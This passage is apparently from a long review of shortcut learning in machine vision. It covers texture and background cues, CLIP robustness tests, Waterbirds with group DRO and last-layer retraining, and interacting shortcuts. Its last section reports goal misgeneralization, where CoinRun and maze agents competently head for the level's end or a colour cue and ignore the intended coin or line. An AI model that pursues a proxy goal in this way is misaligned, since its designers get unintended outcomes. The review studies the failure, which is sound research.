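The dispute is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose visual statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with bottles is a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of parts as local shape. The two studies largely agree about the overall outline. ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when the outline was in pieces. The combined evidence supports a narrower claim than either title: older CNNs relied on small details much more than people do, and different training can reduce the gap.

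### Colour and gloss

Colour is a minor cue for everyday objects. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks recognised grey and coloured versions of the photographs equally well. Burgert and colleagues found small losses when they removed colour; the largest was 14 per cent, for MobileNetV3. When they suppressed both shape and texture, leaving only colour, the networks recognised almost nothing.

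The result depends on what the network has to distinguish. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on medical images, such as photographs of blood cells and skin lesions, and found that removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the datasets. Colour and texture both mattered more for aerial and satellite images than for everyday photographs. Ripe and unripe strawberries differ mainly in colour, so a ripeness classifier probably relies on colour as the medical networks did.

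None of these alterations isolates gloss. A highlight on metal stays bright in a greyscale photograph, and a filter that keeps strong edges may keep the edge of the highlight.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Outdoor robots have to cope with new places, where many visual cues change at once. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied such changes using camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph passing animals. Each camera stays in one spot, so its background hardly changes. Heat or motion triggers the camera, so no photographer chooses the view.

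Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a classifier on images from ten of the locations, then tested it on images taken at the same locations on other days and on images from nine new locations. The strawberry detector of He and colleagues had only the first kind of test.

| Test | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
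|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error more than doubled at new locations. The mix of species was similar in both sets of locations, so it probably does not explain the difference. In a separate run on cropped images, using four times as many training images per location raised accuracy at new locations only from 80.6 to 83.4 per cent.

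The experiment shows that the classifier's accuracy did not transfer, but not how much of the loss came from the background. Cropping removes most of the background, yet the error more than doubled. A cropped image still reflects the lighting, the camera angle and the type of camera, and some cameras used infrared while others used a white flash. Cropping also makes a small animal fill the frame, which could improve accuracy even if the background had no influence.

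Detecting animals transferred to new locations better than identifying their species. A detector that only had to draw a box around each animal scored about 77 per cent at familiar locations and 71 per cent at new ones. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore proposed using a general detector to find animals anywhere, then training a classifier to identify species from a small set of labelled local images. Someone still has to label images from each new region. Researchers still use the 2018 data as a test of geographical shift, for instance in *WildIng* (2026).

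Researchers can measure the influence of the background by altering it and leaving the object untouched. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise only to a background region that networks associated with a category. For loggerhead turtles, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 96.9 to 23.1 per cent, and that of a CLIP model from 84.6 to 30.8. Since the turtles had not changed, the noise must have caused the loss. But noise is unfamiliar to a network, so the size of the drop does not predict how accurate the network would be with an ordinary beach or street in the background.

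*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022) reports that, in a similar experiment, adversarial training unexpectedly made ResNets more sensitive to the background relative to the object. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Robustness to one kind of change evidently does not guarantee robustness to another, although other training methods do reduce reliance on backgrounds.

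Adding a cue to test images can reveal as much as removing one. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) laid a transparent watermark over ImageNet test photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, and the average loss across models was 10.7 percentage points. The models had learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Tests for reliance on texture and background would not have found this cue, because a watermark is neither.

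### Heat maps and the husky experiment

In all these tests, researchers must suspect a cue before they can change it, and a heat map can suggest one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method that hides different parts of an image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The parts with the most weight in the formula mattered most to that prediction.

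To see whether such explanations help people, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

Retellings often omit that the researchers made this classifier bad on purpose, to test whether people would notice its flaw. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often classifiers learn to rely on snow when nobody intends them to.

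The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, two of which were wrong: a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Although the classifier simply detected snow, ten of the students, more than a third, trusted it. Twelve mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing the same images with heat maps, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the images twice without the maps, so a second look may account for some of the change, though the rise from 12 to 25 is large.

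The heat maps worked well here because the snow and the animal were in different parts of the picture. A heat map shows which region mattered to the classification, but not which property of that region. If a map highlighted a strawberry, engineers could not tell whether the detector had used the red colour, the round outline or the seeds, since all of these occupy the same pixels.

Heat maps can also mark the wrong location. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, point out that methods that hide part of an image are sensitive to what replaces it, such as black squares, noise or blur. A standard check is to erase the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how quickly the model's accuracy drops. Agarwal and colleagues ran this check on ten methods with the same model and found large differences, which means that some maps had missed much of the evidence the model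 used.

### Models trained on images and captions

Many newer systems, such as CLIP, learn from pictures and text gathered from the web. CLIP came closest to people of the models in Burgert and colleagues' table. Its training adjusts an image network and a text network so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, a user gives it a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and CLIP picks the caption whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. Early tests suggested that CLIP was much less vulnerable to spurious cues than networks trained on ImageNet.

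Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that those tests were too easy for CLIP because researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. Their test, CounterAnimal, uses photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, ran one CLIP model on the photographs, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 per cent between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. The model's accuracy for polar bears was 97.62 per cent on snow and 70.91 per cent on grass.

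A gap is guaranteed for the model that chose the groups, so the results of other models are better evidence:

| Model | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | OpenAI's collection | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
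| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | DataComp (filtered) | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.37 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

Every model did worse on the hard group. The drop was generally smaller for larger CLIP models and for models trained on carefully filtered data, but adding more data did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks withstand these cues better than CLIP does. But that comparison favours the ImageNet networks because a CLIP model's failures determined which photographs went into the hard group.

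*From What to How* (2025) used a different set of cues and reached the opposite conclusion. It describes more than 220 failure cases, found by looking for internal components of CLIP that contributed unexpectedly to confident predictions. In tests on these and on 50 previously known artefacts, CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than simple classifiers did. It did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with writing inside images. Whether CLIP is more or less robust than older classifiers therefore depends heavily on which model's weaknesses the test targets.

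Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect CLIP to rely on spurious cues. They analyse a simplified setting in which each image has one reliable feature and one spurious feature, such as the background. Training on captions makes the model depend on the spurious feature if that feature almost always agrees with the caption, varies less than the reliable one and takes up enough of the image. They then tested this with training images in which each of nine kinds of object had its own background colour 80 per cent of the time. When they changed which colours went with which objects, CLIP models fine-tuned on captions were no more robust than models fine-tuned on ordinary labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

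It is unclear how much of the CounterAnimal gap comes from the background, because the animal's pose can change too. Accuracy on vultures dropped from 87.76 per cent against the sky to 41.84 per cent in trees, but vultures are normally flying in the sky and perched in trees. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about the poses of flamingos.

They used a new kind of heat map that groups similar patches of an image, stops CLIP from using one group at a time, and measures how far the match between picture and caption falls. When CLIP was wrong, they checked whether the influential patches lay mostly on the animal or on the background. Background errors made up 6.23 per cent of the total in the easy group and 7.26 per cent in the hard group. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

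These figures do not rule out the background as a cause of errors, though, because a heat map shows what contributed to the answer a model gave and cannot show the effect of a missing cue. Suppose that CLIP recognises a polar bear on snow partly by the snow, but calls the same bear on grass a brown bear. The heat map for the second photograph would probably highlight the bear, and the method would count the error as one about the animal, even though the model would have been right if the snow had been there.

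Isolating the animal is a better test because it removes the background from both groups. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that when the researchers did this, the gap stayed almost the same for two strong CLIP models, at around 10 and 6 per cent. Something other than the background must account for much of the difference, at least for those models.

Agarwal and colleagues also changed the background directly. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 categories and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, including a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by 23.78 points on average. It fell by more than 50 points in three categories and hardly changed in three others. Some of the loss may come from the editing, which can alter an object's appearance, and a locomotive in a kitchen is more extreme than a bear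 on grass. Still, the two results are consistent, since CLIP can depend heavily on backgrounds even though they explain only part of its errors on CounterAnimal.

### Models that answer questions about images

A multimodal language model takes an image and a written question and replies in words. Many such models combine an image network like CLIP's with a large language model, whose wider knowledge might in principle correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested two early examples on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible answers for each photograph. MiniGPT4's accuracy fell from 47.99 to 39.73 per cent and LLaVA 1.5's from 40.06 to 30.09. These drops are smaller than those of most CLIP models, but both models were also less accurate to begin with.

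Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, searched for spurious cues more systematically. For each kind of object, GPT-4 proposes things that often appear alongside it, and an object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they contain each one. The tested model then answers yes or no when asked whether the object is there. The effect of a cue on recognition is the difference between two probabilities:

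recognition gap = P("yes" | object and cue) − P("yes" | object without cue)

The effect on false alarms is the same difference for photographs that do not contain the object:

false-alarm gap = P("yes" | cue without object) − P("yes" | neither)

Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants in 96 per cent of street scenes but in only 83 per cent of unusual settings, such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random other images.

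Across the objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate was 88.0 per cent with the strongest cue and 67.6 per cent without it. Its false alarms were 26 times as frequent with the cue as without it. Hosseini and colleagues deliberately report the cue with the largest gap for each object, so these figures are unfavourable to the model. Picking the largest of many differences would produce some gap by chance, but they found, using a random baseline, that chance did not explain their results. The photographs are real and unedited, so a hydrant in a warehouse may also differ in size or angle from one in the street.

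All five models in the study had substantial gaps. The newest is Qwen-3.5-9B, from 2026, and the only closed commercial model is GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. The study did not include the largest systems of 2026, so it doesn't show how large their gaps are. The method also discards cues such as sunlight, because an object detector cannot easily find them, so it would overlook a dependence on gleam like the strawberry robot's.

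Hosseini and colleagues tried phrasing the question in several ways, asking the models to reason before answering, and telling them which cue was misleading, but none of this helped much. When they removed the parts of the image data that showed the object, the models still often reported seeing it. The image network showed the same bias when they tested it without the language model. Better instructions alone are therefore unlikely to remove the bias, including in robots built on models of this kind.

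## Waterbirds: why training favours the easier cue

In natural photographs, the background rarely changes independently of the subject. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) got around this by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Their dataset, Waterbirds, is now a common test for methods meant to stop a network from using a shortcut. Researchers know its misleading cue in advance, so they can also use it to study why a network learns that cue in ordinary training.

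### Birds on the wrong background

The classifier has to decide whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The background is either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training images, 95 per cent of waterbirds have water behind them and 95 per cent of landbirds have land behind them, which gives four groups:

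| Group | Training images | Answer suggested by the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | Wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Right |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | Wrong |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four sizes but assigns them to the wrong groups. The table here follows Sagawa and colleagues, who identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land.

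A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95 per cent of these images but would misclassify every bird in the two small groups. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, a classifier's lowest accuracy on any group, which would be zero for this one.

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further in the ordinary way, by minimising its average error over all the training images. It reached 97.3 per cent average accuracy on test images but only 60.0 per cent on the worst group. Later papers with other training settings report about 74 or 75 per cent on the worst group for the same network, so the size of the gap depends partly on those settings.

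By the end of training, the network classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly. It could do this by memorising them, so a perfect training score on counterexamples does not show that a network has learned to ignore the background. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the images, average test accuracy was already 93.8 per cent, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7 per cent. The network evidently learned to use the background before it learned the exceptions.

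### A calculation with two cues

A much smaller classifier shows why this can happen. Suppose that the strawberry robot decides whether an object is the bucket from two numbers, one for brightness and one for shape. Let *y* be +1 for the bucket and −1 for anything else. On sunny days brightness is always 5*y* and shape is always *y*, so both cues give the right answer every time, but the brightness reading is five times as large. The classifier multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results:

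score = w₁ × brightness + w₂ × shape

It answers "bucket" if the score is positive. Training uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y × score)), which is near zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and grows when the sign is wrong. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest.

Each example changes a cue's weight in proportion to *y* times the reading for that cue. This product is *y* × 5*y* = 5 for brightness and *y* × *y* = 1 for shape. Every example therefore raises the brightness weight five times as much as the shape weight, and the ratio stays at 5:1 however long training continues.

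With weights of 5 and 1, the bucket scores 5 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 26 units, 25 of them from brightness. A street lamp has a brightness of 5 and a shape of −1, so it scores 25 − 1 = 24 units and the classifier calls it a bucket. The larger reading counts twice because it makes its weight grow faster during training and is then multiplied by that weight.

If 5 per cent of the training examples are replaced with counterexamples, brightness is −5*y* in those examples and shape is still *y*. Half of them are lamps (5, −1) and half are buckets in deep shade (−5, 1). In the first step, the weight on brightness grows by 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5 units for every unit that the weight on shape grows. A shaded bucket then scores −5 × 4.5 + 1 = −21.5, and a lamp scores +21.5. The classifier gets every counterexample wrong and every other example right, much like ResNet-50 after one pass through Waterbirds.

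But only shape now predicts the correct answer every time. The largest-margin solution, which keeps the nearest example as far as possible from the boundary between the two answers, gives brightness no weight. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this solution slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the classifier takes about 240 steps to get the counterexamples right. The brightness weight then settles at about 0.29, while the shape weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, brightness still contributes about a fifth of an ordinary bucket's score.

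Counting each counterexample 19 times removes the delay. The two kinds of example then have equal influence, so their effects on the brightness weight cancel out and the first step uses shape alone.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives this result for any number of cues. When every cue is always right in training, each cue's influence on the score is proportional to the square of the cue's size, which gives the 25 to 1 in the example. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses using AI tools for much of it, including the proofs and experiments. The two-cue case is simple enough to check by hand.

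### Simple cues and available cues

In the calculation, brightness dominates because its readings are larger. A real network receives pixels and has to learn to compute each cue from them, which is easier for some cues than others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the categories as well as that cue allows. In their example of telling white swans from bears, a simple rule based on colour works except on polar bears, while a rule based on shape could be almost perfect but needs a more complicated boundary.

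To see which kind of cue networks use, Shah and colleagues put a handwritten digit above a small photograph of a vehicle. A zero always appeared above a car and a one above a truck, so either half of the image was enough to give the answer. After training, they shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference, so the networks had learned to use only the digit.

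In a related experiment on artificial data, Shah and colleagues limited the simplest cue to 95 per cent accuracy, while each of the more complex cues allowed 100 per cent. The networks still relied entirely on the simplest cue. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training reliably corrected this.

Such results may not carry over to ordinary photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that experimenters used partly artificial images because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The paper gives one and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are far smaller than those in robots.

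In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that affect whether a network uses a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue indicates the right answer in training, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They made images containing a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave evidence about the category. When both colours were right 90 per cent of the time, ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape. If the circle was large enough, the network relied too heavily on its colour even when the square's colour was more predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of an image than the object does, which may help to explain why networks use them.

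Hermann and colleagues also found that linear classifiers, which add up weighted readings, had little bias towards the more available cue. The classifier in the calculation is linear and has a strong bias, but it learned from cues that were never wrong, while theirs were noisy. With noisy cues, there is a single best set of weights, and a reading five times as large gets a weight one fifth as large if the two cues are equally reliable. In Alavi's formulas, the size of the readings matters when the cues are perfect, but only reliability matters when the cues are independently noisy and the data are plentiful. Hermann and colleagues found that networks with nonlinear hidden units were biased even with noisy cues, and that deeper networks were more biased.

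On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99 per cent predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with mismatched birds and backgrounds fell much further than it would have for a statistically ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background raised accuracy on those images. The engineers in Alexander's story could similarly make the bucket's gleam less available by painting the bucket matt during training.

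Waterbirds has another easy cue besides the background, the imbalance between its classes. Landbirds make up 76.8 per cent of the training images, so a classifier could get that share right by always answering "landbird". *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that this imbalance itself became a shortcut. For a waterbird on land, both the background and the imbalance favour the wrong answer. The paper also found that a cue's measured availability rose as the cue became more predictive, so availability and predictivity may be harder to separate in practice than in Hermann and colleagues' artificial data.

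### Group-robust training

If engineers know which cue is misleading, they can label it and train the network to do well on every combination of cue and category. Sagawa and colleagues do this with a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, but group DRO minimises the average loss of the group that is doing worst:

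minimise over θ the value of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights of the network and L_g is the average loss in group *g*. Training works as follows:

1. Engineers label every training image with its background as well as its bird, which sorts the images into the four groups.
2. The training program gives each group a share of influence, and the shares add up to one.
3. The program takes an image from one of the groups and computes its loss. It raises that group's share by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the shares.
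4. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the image. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the group's share.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with more images, so a group with a high loss gains influence until the network improves on it.

A large network can memorise the training images, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves group DRO almost nothing to correct. With standard settings, group DRO classified every training image correctly but reached only 76.9 per cent on the worst group of test images. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every training image perfectly, and worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 per cent. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 21.3 per cent, because keeping average accuracy high lowered accuracy on the rare groups.

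Small groups are also easier to memorise, so a low training loss on a small group is weaker evidence that the network will do well on new images from that group. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of images in the group and C is a constant they chose using validation images. With C = 2, this adds about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5 per cent. With C = 4, the adjustment was too large and made the network worse on the larger groups.

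In their final comparison, group DRO scored 91.4 per cent on the worst group and 93.5 per cent on average, while ordinary training scored 63.7 and 97.0. Group DRO was therefore almost 28 points better on the worst group but 3.5 points worse on average. Some loss of average accuracy is to be expected when a network stops using a cue that is right 95 per cent of the time.

The simple remedy from the calculation, giving equal weight to all four groups, did nearly as well on Waterbirds, with 88.0 per cent accuracy on the worst group. On a set of sentence pairs, it reached only 64.8 per cent, below ordinary training at 66.4 and group DRO at 77.7. Fixed weights can overemphasise a rare group, whereas group DRO adjusts the weights as the losses change.

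The background labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was gender. They replaced the gender labels with labels for lipstick and four irrelevant properties. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 78.9 per cent, still far above the 37.8 per cent achieved by ordinary training. But someone had to guess that gender, or something closely related to it, might be the problem.

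### Retraining the last layer

Labelling every training image is expensive, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that it may not be necessary. They trained ResNet-50 normally on Waterbirds, then tested it on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent on the usual backgrounds. Even a network trained without any mismatched birds scored 94 per cent on grey, but only 38.4 per cent with backgrounds. The networks had learned to tell the birds apart but gave too much weight to the background when there was one.

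The last layer of a classifier is a good place to correct that balance. The earlier layers turn an image into a long list of numbers, and the last layer gives each number a weight and adds them up, like the classifier in the calculation. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, with no background labels.
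2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Collect a small set of images with known backgrounds, and keep equal numbers from each group.
4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful numbers to zero. Repeat this with ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

They compared the results with those of other methods on Waterbirds, including Just Train Twice, which trains one network to find difficult images and then gives those images extra weight when training a second.

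| Method | Images that need background labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images, to choose settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images, for settings and training | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Engineers normally use validation images, which are kept separate from the training set, only to choose training settings. In Waterbirds the validation set is unusually helpful, because Sagawa and colleagues put half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds on each background. Judging by its size and make-up, it contains well over a hundred waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Last-layer retraining narrowly beats group DRO, but the comparison is not like for like, because last-layer retraining learns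 directly from these images. A robot builder who had recorded only sunny days would have to collect a balanced set before using this method.

The method also depends on the earlier layers having learned the right cue. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated a version of Shah and colleagues' experiment with digits and vehicles, training the networks from scratch. If the digit agreed with the vehicle in 95 or 99 per cent of training images, a network with a retrained last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as one trained on vehicles alone. If the two always agreed, it did much worse. When they used a second digit or a piece of clothing instead of the vehicle, both of which are easier to recognise, retraining worked well even when the two cues always agreed. Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore complex cues therefore holds in full only under fairly extreme conditions.

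Retraining the last layer also had a smaller effect on the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues studied. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers of an ordinary ImageNet network and trained a new last layer on stylized images, the share of shape choices rose from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent. This was a far smaller rise than Geirhos and colleagues got by training the whole network on such images. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the most accurate network from Geirhos and colleagues, trained on both ordinary and stylized images, chose by shape only 20.5 per cent of the time. Its better accuracy therefore cannot have come from choosing by shape more often in those conflict images.

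### More than one shortcut

Waterbirds has one deliberate shortcut, but a real field has many. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* introduced the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens with two. The classifier must identify the body type of the car in each image, and both the background and a second object tend to match that type. The second object matches it 95 per cent of the time, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026). The training set is balanced, with 4,000 images of each type. The main finding was that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on the other.

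Alavi offers a simple explanation. If a classifier adds up evidence from several cues, a misleading cue can cancel out another misleading cue, and removing one of them takes away that accidental protection. Suppose that the strawberry robot gives 2 points for a bucket's shape, 3 for gleam and 2 for standing in the usual spot, and subtracts the same number when gleam or the usual spot is missing. It recognises the bucket if the total is above zero:

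| Cues in use | Dull bucket, usual spot | Gleaming bucket, new spot | Dull bucket, new spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, gleam and spot | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, recognised | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, recognised | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3, missed |
| Shape and gleam | 2 − 3 = −1, missed | 2 + 3 = 5, recognised | 2 − 3 = −1, missed |
| Shape only | 2, recognised | 2, recognised | 2, recognised |

Moving the bucket around during training would teach the robot to ignore the spot. It would then miss a dull bucket in the usual spot, which it used to recognise, even though the weight on gleam had not changed. The worst total would still improve, from −3 to −1. In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on other groups. Engineers who test only one misleading cue at a time might conclude that their repair had made the robot worse.

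Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a watermark that matched the type of bird 90 per cent of the time. Training with swapped backgrounds reduced accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on images where only the watermark was misleading. Training with altered watermarks reduced accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 per cent with swapped backgrounds and to 85.8 per cent with altered watermarks. It reached 98.2 per cent when both cues varied.

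However, shortcuts do not always strengthen each other. *MiMu* (2025) found that networks trained with several shortcuts often performed between the levels they reached with each shortcut alone. One suggested reason is that a weak shortcut makes a network rely less on a strong one. According to the paper, the effects of such interactions remain unknown.

Adding shortcuts also makes group labels less useful, because each new two-way cue doubles the number of groups and the important ones become very small. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 8,000 small images with four artificial cues, including a coloured tint and a border, that each matched the animal 95 per cent of the time. All four cues are misleading in only one image in 160,000, so a training set of this size will usually contain no such image. Ordinary training scored 99.2 per cent on images like those in training but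 zero on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 34.4 per cent with group DRO, 43.6 with last-layer retraining, and 70.9 when all four cues varied independently during training. The last figure is close to the roughly 73 per cent achievable from the animals alone.

### Editing images instead of labelling groups

Varying a cue in this way requires no examples of the rare groups, because engineers can make them by editing ordinary images. Alavi's method, PEEL, tries out edits such as replacing the background, measures how much each one changes the classifier's score, checks whether the edit has left the object intact, and retrains the network on the edited images. The worst-group results are from 2026:

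| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% |
| PEEL with exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| PEEL with AI-generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% |

The exact edits are possible only because researchers assembled these images from separate parts. With ordinary photographs, an image-editing model has to make the changes. Only 14 to 43 per cent of Alavi's generated edits that passed the automatic check actually changed the type of background.

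An edit that changes the object can do more harm. On the version of Waterbirds with watermarks, Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other type in 5 per cent of the edited images but kept the old label. When training varied only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. In effect, the false labels made the bird a less reliable cue, so the network relied more on the watermark.

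*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, criticises how researchers evaluate such methods. They rarely compare a new method with similar ones, and they usually test only whether a network avoids a shortcut they already know about, so a network can pass by switching to an untested one.

Alavi points out that no method can always identify shortcuts from the training data alone. Group labels, balanced images and edits all supply the missing information, but people have to decide what to label, balance or edit.

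## Maze agents: pursuing a colour or a shape

A classifier that relies on a misleading cue gives a wrong label, but an agent makes a long series of moves, so it can avoid every obstacle, find an efficient route and still arrive at the wrong place. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though its training reward was correct. The clearest experiments use simple computer games. These are closer to Alexander's story than image classifiers are, because the designers reward the right outcome and the agent learns to follow a cue.

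### A coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

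An agent heading for the end of a level sometimes touches the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so it must have had some influence on them. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and a larger share of such levels helped more.

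An agent that goes to the end of the level might be heading for the wall or simply moving right. To separate these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable:

| Possible goal | Coin moved elsewhere | End wall made passable |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Goes to the end | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Passes through the wall |
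| What the agents did | Usually went to the end | Passed through all 114 times they reached it |

The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current screen. Its estimates were highest at the end wall, and across 950 images a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agents moved right, past that wall, so the same reward had led two parts of the network to rely on different cues, neither of which was the coin.

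Agents can learn to rely on a cue even when it is imperfect. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents later went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Spreading the cheese over a region around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

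### A yellow gem or a red line

In another version of the maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so they could not rely on its location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agents went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the route to the gem passed through the red line.

Whether the agent is wrong to choose the yellow gem over the red line depends on what its designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues call the choice goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. In CoinRun the coin is clearly the right goal, but rewarding an agent for reaching yellow lines doesn't determine whether a yellow gem or a red line is the better substitute. The test measures whether colour or shape has more influence on the agent, much as the picture of a cat with an elephant's skin is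 used to compare the influence of shape and texture.

The experiment also had a technical weakness, because the agents received images reduced from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined 100 levels and found that the reduction erased the red line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent that went to the gem may often have had no line in its image.

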